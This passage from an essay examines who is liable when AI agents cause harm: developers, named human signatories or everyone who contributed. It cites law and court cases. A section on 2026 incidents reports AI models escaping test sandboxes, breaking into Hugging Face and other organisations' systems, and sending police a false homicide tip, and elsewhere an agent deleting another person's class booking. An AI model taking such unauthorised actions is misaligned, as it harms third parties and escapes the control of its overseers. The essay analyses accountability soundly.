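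| Firms using the model | Who acts | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Developer | $1,000,000 | $4,800,000 | $3,800,000 |
| 200 | Every firm | $4,000,000 | $5,400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 20 | Developer | $1,000,000 | $480,000 | −$520,000 |
| 20 | Every firm | $400,000 | $540,000 | $140,000 |

With 200 firms, the developer should act, even though its precaution is less thorough. If it passed on the cost, each firm's yearly bill would rise by 5,000 dollars, a quarter of what checking by hand would cost. With 20 firms, the firms should act instead. The argument for making the developer responsible is therefore strongest for faults that recur across many customers, and much weaker for a fault that matters only in one firm's unusual line of work.

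The cheapest arrangement may also involve both the developer and the firm. After the developer's correction, 6,000 dollars of harm per firm remains, so checking every name is no longer worth the cost. But a firm might spend 2,000 dollars on checking only the reports that accuse somebody of fraud, and prevent most of that harm. Herbosch similarly accepts that it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable when a doctor uses a diagnostic tool in full knowledge of its error rate, because the doctor can easily avoid relying on it alone.

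### What a victim would have to prove

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a user in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed somebody else to make room. If that person sued the agent's developer, what they had to prove would depend on the legal rule.

Under *negligence*, victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, under which a precaution was required if it cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If both skipped the extra training, the developer with 200 customers would fail this test and the one with 20 would pass. But victims seldom have the figures this test requires, and it may be impossible to tell whether a carefully trained agent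 would have done the same thing.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice law, where courts can compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. If careful training would have had a 60% chance of preventing a $10,000 loss, the developer would pay $6,000.

Under *strict liability*, the victim would have to show only that the agent caused the harm, no matter how carefully the developer had trained or tested it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose this rule on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Another law professor, Weil, had argued in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts or legislatures should change the law because the need to prove negligence leaves too much harm uncompensated. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*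 (2026), Weil still considers the law inadequate.

*Product liability* lies between the two. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American law holds the maker strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. For design defects, the victim generally has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence. Herbosch explains that courts will usually treat an AI system's errors as design defects because the errors stem from training. He would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that the developer would be strictly liable for it.

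A court can sometimes infer fault from what happened, without looking inside the software. Anat Lior, also a law professor, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The same reasoning might work for an agent that breaks into a booking system. It works less well for a false sentence, which can come from a bad source, a vague instruction or a careless handoff as easily as from the model.

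### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules with AI in mind. According to a European Parliament summary, the new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can make an AI system count as a new product. The official text is *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024).

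Under the directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness, but the injured person has to prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including misuse that is not unreasonable, and how the product's ability to learn affects its safety. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the instructions. It also remains liable for harm from unexpected behaviour if it designed the product to be able to develop such behaviour. Like California's AB 316, this leaves the manufacturer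 little room to blame the product's behaviour for the harm.

The directive makes proof easier for claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, for instance because it lacked the logging that the law requires. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify for this lower standard. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

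A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect, although member states may abolish this defence for certain products. The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to victims by contract, or reduce what it owes them on the grounds that a third party also contributed to the damage. An operator's carelessness would therefore not reduce a victim's claim against the developer.

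Still, false text alone does not give anyone a claim under the directive. It covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for any professional purpose. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count on their own, and only natural persons can claim. A person whose reputation suffers from a false report must rely on other laws.

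Text that leads to physical harm is harder to classify. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose and a patient follows the advice. The directive covers such an injury, and the chatbot is a product. But the directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The patient's lawyer would argue that the defect lay in the software that produced the advice, and the developer's lawyer would compare the advice to a misprint in a textbook. The patient's argument seems better, because the developer designed the software to answer such questions, whereas an e-book stores an answer its author wrote. Courts have not yet settled the point.

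### US bills and Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no comparable federal law. Axios describes federal AI legislation as slow. The main AI-specific law Congress has passed, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without consent. A Senate bill on children's online safety would require platforms to take reasonable care when designing features that keep minors engaged, but the version the House passed omits that duty. Neither the act nor the bill would settle who pays for an agent's mistakes at work.

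Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks want to hold developers financially responsible under existing liability law, and expect this to work better than new rules. But there are few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user is liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

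A discrimination case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing how far a software vendor is responsible for what its customers do with its tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

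Workday replied that it only sells software. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may be its customers' agent, meaning that it acts on their behalf. Federal discrimination law defines an "employer" to include its agents. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, which was rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It made no difference to the court that software did this work instead of a person.

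In the judge's hypothetical, a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers do not know this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. A rule that holds only operators responsible can leave the same gap outside hiring when the developer knows something the operators do not.

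The same court also limited the theory. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that an employer who sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet does not make the spreadsheet's maker its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Workday's potential liability therefore depends on what its own AI does, and the employer remains responsible for the criteria it picks itself.

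*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday. On November 10, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court will hear the dispute on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

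The case only partly supports the developer view. Workday built tools for one purpose and, if Mobley is right, took over part of an employer's job. A company that licenses a general-purpose model to a research firm hasn't taken over any such task. Mobley's argument also rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, and suing the vendor doesn't remove the employers' responsibility.

### When developers run their own models

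In several incidents in 2026, the developer was also the operator. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment; one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

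Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It notified everyone affected and arranged for METR to investigate. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so even in these cases a second company had a part in what went wrong.

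Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes nearest to accepting responsibility. The company attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Since only Anthropic can retrain Claude, the company was admitting that part of the remedy lies with the developer. It explained the causes but did not accept legal liability. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found no clear answer in the law.

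In another incident, the operator and the developer were different organisations. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute was running the model, which Anthropic developed, and had deliberately given it internet access. The institute is responsible for those actions on the operator view, and Anthropic is responsible on the developer view.

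In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police fits this description. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the real-world impact of such cases minimal. It notified the government agencies concerned, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Eastland reports that the Trump administration's AI task force responded by warning developers against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

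The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so its investigation may establish whether the companies misled or mistreated consumers without deciding who should compensate the organisations whose systems their models entered. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents on the Hugging Face break-in.

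### Objections and replies

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use of it. A fair comparison is with a manufacturer of general-purpose tools, who is responsible for a blade that comes loose but not for every cut. This is fairer than the comparison developers might make with a telephone company, which Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, gives as an example of a carrier that transmits whatever callers say and is not liable for their words. A telephone company does not compose the conversation, as a model does. A model that merges similar names has a fault that matters in almost any use, and its developer can test for it without knowing who the customers are. The objection that the developer could not foresee the use is a good one when the danger comes from an unusual use. Herbosch adds that a developer that had to pay for all misuse might withhold imperfect tools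 that do more good than harm.

Holding the developer responsible is harder when a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot recall or correct the copies that others run and alter. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer. These rules usually leave a victim with someone to sue. They would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, because nobody has publicly identified the model that wrote the attack on him or whoever last modified it.

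The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan has objected that liability may also discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. In a negligence case, a test that reveals a danger can become evidence that the developer knew about it. The Workday case shows how companies may react. Workday's lawyers selected the data for its bias tests and used the results to give legal advice, and Strydom reports that the court allowed the company to keep those tests confidential. Anthropic, by contrast, found its break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that feared lawsuits more might have searched less.

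Strict liability removes part of this problem, since a developer that must pay regardless of what it knew gains nothing from ignorance and can save money by finding faults early. But the developer still has a reason to hide harm that has already happened, so a separate rule should require it to report incidents, with penalties for concealment that exceed what it would lose by disclosing them. The EU's presumption against defendants who withhold evidence has a similar purpose, but it helps only victims who already know whom to sue.

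The last difficulty concerns component parts. A carmaker chooses its brakes, tests them and sells the whole car. If the brakes are defective, the EU directive lets an injured person claim from both the carmaker and the brake maker. The brake maker can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. All this assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance.

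An agent organisation may choose some of its parts while it works. An orchestrator can call on another company's agent that nobody selected or tested beforehand. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a component that it supplied or whose integration it authorised, but making a connection technically possible does not by itself count as consent. The orchestrator's manufacturer could therefore deny that the outside agent was part of its product. The victim might still claim from the outside agent's manufacturer, if they can find out which agent it was.

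A better reply is that courts must also consider how other products will foreseeably affect the one in question. An orchestrator that accepts whatever an unfamiliar agent sends it may be defective. The company that decided how much the orchestrator should trust outside agents would then bear the cost, and that company is often best able to prevent the harm.

### What the developer owes Corvane Freight

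According to the developer view, the Corvane accusation began with a fault in the model that both search agents used. Many other customers probably face the same fault, so the developer could reduce it with less effort than all of them would need together.

The new EU directive would nevertheless give Corvane no claim, because Corvane is a company and a lost contract is a purely financial loss. Even a self-employed driver who lost the same contract would have no claim for the money alone.

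Corvane could sue the developer for negligence instead. It would have to show that a careful developer would have reduced the confusion or warned about it. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties who have no dealings with each other. Corvane's case would be strongest if the developer's own tests had shown how often the model merged similar names and the developer had withheld the results from its customers, because the research firm would have relied on the model without knowing what to check.

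If the developer had warned the firm clearly, more of the responsibility would shift to the firm. The firm knew that it was selling accusations of fraud, and looking up a registration number would have taken little effort. The developer would still need to correct its faulty model, but the firm could have stopped this sentence from reaching the client more easily than the developer could.

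## The view that a named person must direct the work and sign it

On this view, no composed output should leave an organisation until a named person has directed the work and signed the result, and that person then answers for it. The human director of the report on Corvane Freight approved it by signing it before it reached the client. The firm may still have to pay Corvane, and the developer may still have to correct its model. But those remedies come after the harm, whereas a director whose name will be on a report has a reason to read it before it is sent.

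### Why a person

Whoever answers for a text must be able to explain how it came about, correct it if it is wrong and bear the consequences. An agent can do something that resembles the first two. If Corvane asks why the report accuses it of fraud, a model will produce reasons, though these may not match how the sentence arose. It can also rewrite the sentence in seconds. But it cannot withdraw the report or apologise on the firm's behalf unless people at the firm authorise it to, and by the time Corvane complains, the sessions in which the agents did the work have ended. An agent also has no salary, licence or reputation, so the prospect of losing them cannot make it careful.

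The firm itself could withdraw the report and pay damages. Supporters of a named signatory reply that a company knows only what the people in it know. If nobody has the job of understanding a report, everybody can assume that somebody else has read it, much as participants in Darley and Latané's experiment could assume that another listener would help. Putting one person's name on the report makes that assumption harder.

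### Directing, reviewing, approving and signing

Each of these four acts makes a person responsible for different things. Someone who *directs* the work chooses the question, the sources and the tools, and has to defend those choices. In the Corvane case, they would have to explain why the agents could look into fraud without consulting a company register. Someone who *reviews* a text compares it with the evidence and answers for mistakes that a careful reader with the same material would have found, but may have no power to stop its release. Whoever *approves* the text has that power and answers for the decision to release it, but may rely on a reviewer they have good reason to trust.

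A person who *signs* the work agrees to take questions and complaints from people who saw none of it being done. What else the signatory promises depends on the setting. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer therefore promises to have made that inquiry but does not guarantee that the arguments are correct.

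At a newspaper, a reporter, a fact-checker and an editor may share these four acts. The Corvane director nominally performed all four but only skimmed the work, so the client received it signed but not properly reviewed by any human.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, treats authorship as responsibility as well as credit. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires each author to contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

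Under the last condition, authors agree to make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about accuracy or integrity. They do not guarantee every figure, but they cannot ignore a letter pointing out that one is wrong. They should also know which co-author is responsible for which part.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January 2026 it added a section on AI to its recommendations. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, and asks them to disclose which tool they used and why. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) also bars AI authors, and adds that AI tools are not legal entities and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or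 manage copyright. This legal reason would weaken if a legislature gave agents legal personality, but the reason based on responsibility would not.

The ICMJE conditions exclude some people too. General supervision of a research group doesn't by itself make anyone an author, and a person who gives agents a one-line task and skims the result has arguably done less than a supervisor. If agents design, analyse and write a study, perhaps nobody qualifies. Papers signed by a model have appeared elsewhere, but a journal that follows these rules could not publish the study until some person had done enough work on it. Supporters would welcome that delay, although it is a drawback when the study is correct and useful.

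### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts have enforced this view more often than anyone else. In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without checking it. The court held the researcher and the firm responsible as well as the signer. Under Rule 11, a law firm is normally jointly responsible for what its lawyers sign.

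The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a legal software company. The tracker counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Most of the other American decisions presumably involved people representing themselves.

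Some penalties are now large. ComplexDiscovery reports 109,700 dollars in sanctions and costs against one lawyer in Oregon, and a 30,000-dollar fine from a federal appeals court. An Alabama lawyer had to pay more than 55,000 dollars of the other side's fees, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* adds that the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly 39,000 dollars to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

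The growing number of cases is some evidence against the view that a signature prevents errors, since every one of those lawyers knew they were responsible for what they filed. But lawyers' use of AI has also grown, and the database does not record how many false citations lawyers caught before filing because they were worried about signing. The cases are better evidence that a signature makes enforcement quick. Judges have not had to work out which model invented a citation or why, because a lawyer could have checked whether the cited case existed.

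UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This check is needed even when filers use specialised legal research tools. The same article cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading tools of this kind produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%.

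### A conference that tests understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has started to examine whether authors understand what they sign. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Its *Call for Papers* for 2027 therefore requires all listed authors to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents. Authors must give their names, post their papers publicly and appear on no more than five submissions. They may use language models but must disclose any substantive use.

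STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a 20 to 30 minute video for each paper, in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the results and the main ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to help with the slides. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

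A recording is an imperfect test of understanding because only one of several authors has to speak, a model may have helped with the script, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Understanding is also separate from correctness, because a computer can check a formal proof that none of its authors could explain, and a fluent speaker can present a flawed one. STOC's committee cares about understanding apart from correctness because people come to the conference to learn from the speakers.

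In the Corvane case the two are harder to separate, because no computer could certify that the accusation was true. If the director had had to spend five minutes explaining how the firm knew about the fraud, they would probably have opened the court judgment and seen that it named the other company.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight cover only high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk.

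The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the operator acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

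The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Operators must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Both articles place these duties on the developer or operator, not on the employee who oversees the system. The employee must be able to refuse an output but does not have to sign it.

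Neither article applies yet. The EU's 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. The high-risk categories include a system that screens job applicants but not a report on whether a haulage company is trustworthy.

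Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires operators to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave the label off if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, so checking the spelling is not enough. The Corvane report probably needed no label because it went privately to one client, but the director's skim would not have met this standard of review.

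### Company directors

Board members have legal duties that cover some decisions made by agents, though there is little case law on this. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence and to exercise independent judgment. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and must not ignore the system's warnings. A board could breach these duties by letting agents approve loans without asking how anyone would notice a fault, but one wrong decision would not usually put it in breach if it had set up sensible supervision.

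The duty is stricter for documents that the law requires the board to approve. In 2011 the Federal Court of Australia ruled against directors of the property group Centro, who had approved accounts that classed about 1.5 billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, and in their defence they cited the volume and complexity of their board papers. The judge held that they had to read and understand the accounts themselves, and that a board can control how much information it receives. The same reasoning would apply to accounts drafted by agents.

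Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees or on carefully chosen experts. Software is none of these, so a board that acts on an agent's analysis is safer if a competent employee has checked it. However, directors owe all these duties to the company. If the research firm's board supervised its agents badly, the firm might have a claim against the directors, but Corvane could not sue them for breaching this duty.

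### Two texts with names on them

The Gradient Institute's report on multi-agent systems for the Australian government has five named authors. Reid and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to search and summarise literature and to help with writing and editing. They say that the framework, analysis and conclusions are their own and that they verified every factual claim and citation. They accept full responsibility for the text and how they produced it. The department that commissioned the work accepts no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

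Readers cannot confirm that the five checked everything. But if somebody finds an invented citation, they have already given up the excuse that a tool put it there. Because the five also answer for the process, a critic could fairly ask which of them did the checking and how.

The other example is an article that the technology site Ars Technica published in February 2026 about the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The article attributed to him sentences he had never said or written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site removed the article the same day. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, later called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. One of the two named writers, Benj Edwards, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally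 used ChatGPT's paraphrases of Shambaugh's blog as quotations. He also said that he and his co-writer had written the text of the article themselves.

Shambaugh sees the episode as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to be angry with, and the publication had a reputation to repair, whereas the agent that attacked him was untraceable. He was not fully satisfied, because Ars Technica removed the whole article and did not at first explain why, and some people concluded that his story was false. The names on the article did not prevent the error, but they made it possible to get an explanation and an apology within days.

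The second writer, Kyle Orland, is a harder case. He said he had always followed the site's rule against publishing AI-generated material, to the best of his knowledge at the time. If a writer who takes a byline promises only that their own work is honest, his answer is sufficient. Under the ICMJE's conditions, he would also have had to help correct the error, but he would not necessarily be to blame for it.

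### The moral crumple zone

The term *moral crumple zone* comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and describes a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, but this person protects the system and the reputation of the company that built it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the design of the control room had misled them.

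The checking agent's pass was a similar indicator for the Corvane director. It meant that the draft agreed with the search agents' notes, but a busy director could easily take it to mean that the accusation was true. The drafting agent had also dropped the search agents' "probably", so a director who received only the finished report had no sign of doubt.

A firm could even exploit the rule by employing one person to sign hundreds of reports a week. When a report turned out to be false, the firm could dismiss the signer and leave the agents unchanged. The signature would satisfy clients without making the reports more accurate. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a related warning that people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

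### When a signature should bind

Defenders of the view can accept Elish's point and limit the rule, so that a signature makes someone fully responsible only if they had enough time to check the text, access to the evidence behind it, and the power to refuse without being punished. This limit is in line with Article 26, which requires competence, authority and support, and with Porter and colleagues' standards for assigning a role fairly.

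In two American cases, judges dealt with the first of these conditions. Both involved local counsel, lawyers who file documents in their home court on behalf of colleagues from elsewhere. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented citations but imposed 3,000-dollar sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. In Mississippi, a judge fined four lawyers a total of 8,000 dollars and barred two of them from the court for two years. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes the judge's warning about "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

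The Delaware judge still found a breach by the lawyer who had little time, so the lack of time seems to have affected the penalty without being a complete defence. That seems sensible, because any careless signatory could claim to have been busy, and a lawyer with no time to read a filing can usually decline to sign it or ask the court for an extension.

An employee often has less freedom. They should at least be able to write on the report what they did not check, for example that nobody had confirmed the identity of the company in the court judgment. If their employer forbids that, the manager who set the workload and the rules should answer for the report instead. The manager would still be a named person, but further from the text and less likely to notice a false sentence in it. The limited rule is therefore fairer to signatories, but it gives up some of the error prevention that made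 the view attractive. It also assumes that people with enough time and information catch errors, which is an empirical question.

### What the director owes Corvane Freight

The director signed the accusation, so on this view they owe Corvane an explanation and must help correct the report, whatever conditions they worked under. Whether they also deserve blame depends on those conditions.

If the firm gave the director an hour, the agents' notes and the court judgment, and would have accepted a delay, the director is to blame. The accusation of fraud was the most damaging sentence in the report, and the director could have compared the name in the judgment with the supplier's name in a minute. The checking agent's approval and the developer's faulty model don't excuse skipping that comparison.

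Now suppose the firm expected 40 signatures in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes for each report, and gave the director only the finished text. The director could still have asked where the accusation came from, and bears some blame for not asking. But most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota and withheld the notes, and that person should have had to sign for the arrangement.

The signature does not release the firm from its own responsibility to Corvane in either case. An employee may be unable to pay for a lost freight contract, and the firm chose both the agents and the person who signed for them.

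## The view that responsibility should be divided among all who contributed

The research firm, the developer and the human director could each have kept the false accusation against Corvane Freight from reaching the client, and each can truthfully say the same of the other two. Supporters of divided responsibility would hold everyone who contributed to the harm responsible for part of it, in proportion to their contribution, so they need a way to measure contributions.

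### When several companies' agents work together

Dividing responsibility makes most sense when no single company put the system together. In June 2026, Srinivasan described on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog how one company's orchestrator may hand part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. No person chose that combination, and the operator may not know which agents took part. California's AB 316 stops all the companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not divide the damages among them.

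Suppose the research firm's orchestrator had found its helpers in this way. Search agents A and B come from two different companies, and the checking agent comes from a third. Both search agents wrongly connect Corvane Freight with the court judgment, the checking agent approves the draft, and Corvane loses 90,000 dollars. If only the checking agent's company pays, the companies whose agents made the mistake pay nothing. If only the company that supplied agent A pays, it can fairly object that agent B made the same mistake.

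Judging each party separately can also leave some of them with no reason to take care. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, studied the usual legal test, under which a party is not liable if the harm would have happened anyway. If there were no checking agent and either search error was enough to cause the loss, neither search company would be liable. If care costs each company 5,000 dollars, neither gains by spending the money while the other is careless. Lando and Schweizer show that both companies can therefore stay careless, although it is also a stable outcome for both to be careful. If two careless companies had to pay 45,000 dollars each, both would spend the 5,000 on care.

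This argument is weaker if the checking agent is reliable. If the checking company risked having to pay the whole 90,000 dollars, it would spend 5,000 on care, and the accusation would not get out however careless the search companies were. But no checking agent catches everything, and a company that is liable for everybody's errors may go bankrupt.

### Three rules for dividing the damages

If a court sets the checking company's share at 60,000 dollars and each search company's share at 15,000, the amount Corvane receives will depend on the liability rule.

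Under *joint and several liability*, Corvane can collect the full 90,000 dollars from any of the three companies. Ferey and Dehez (2016) explain in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that whichever company pays can claim the others' shares back from them. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of two hunters who both shoot the same person, who would have died from either shot. Nobody can say which part of the death each hunter caused, so each is liable for all of it. In effect, each wrongdoer insures the victim against the other's bankruptcy. If the checking company cannot pay, Corvane still receives 90,000 dollars, and the two search companies end up paying 45,000 each, three times their own shares.

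Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share. If the checking company cannot pay, Corvane receives 30,000 dollars and bears the other 60,000. Arizona adopted this rule for most cases in 1988 because solvent defendants who were barely at fault had been paying the shares of insolvent ones. Myers, in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona*, considers the new rule about as unjust as the old one because the loss now falls on the victim.

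Other American states mix the two rules. According to a chart by the law firm White and Williams (2020), Kansas divides damages strictly by fault, while Iowa imposes joint liability only on defendants who are at least 50% at fault, and only for economic losses. Under Iowa's rule, only the checking company in the example would be jointly liable, which would not help Corvane if that company went bankrupt. The American Law Institute (2000), whose summaries of the law guide American courts, also describes joint liability with reallocation, in which the court spreads a bankrupt party's share over the remaining parties, including a victim who was partly at fault.

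Srinivasan suggests joint and several liability or proportionate fault as possible rules for agents from different companies. Another option is a *rebuttable presumption*, under which the court would assume that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer proved otherwise. This would spare Corvane from reconstructing a chain of agents it never saw, and give the developer a reason to record what its orchestrator does. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, which company built it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

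The proposal does not say who bears the loss if a company cannot pay. If the checking company is bankrupt, the orchestrator's developer would presumably pay Corvane and have nobody to recover the money from. If the orchestrator's developer is bankrupt, Corvane would have to prove its case against the other companies after all, unless the law also made them jointly liable.

Joint and several liability seems the better starting point for victims like Corvane. It can be harsh on a small company that has to pay 90,000 dollars when its own share is 15,000. But that company can decide who may call its agent and on what terms, while Corvane had no say in those decisions.

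### Contracts and indemnities

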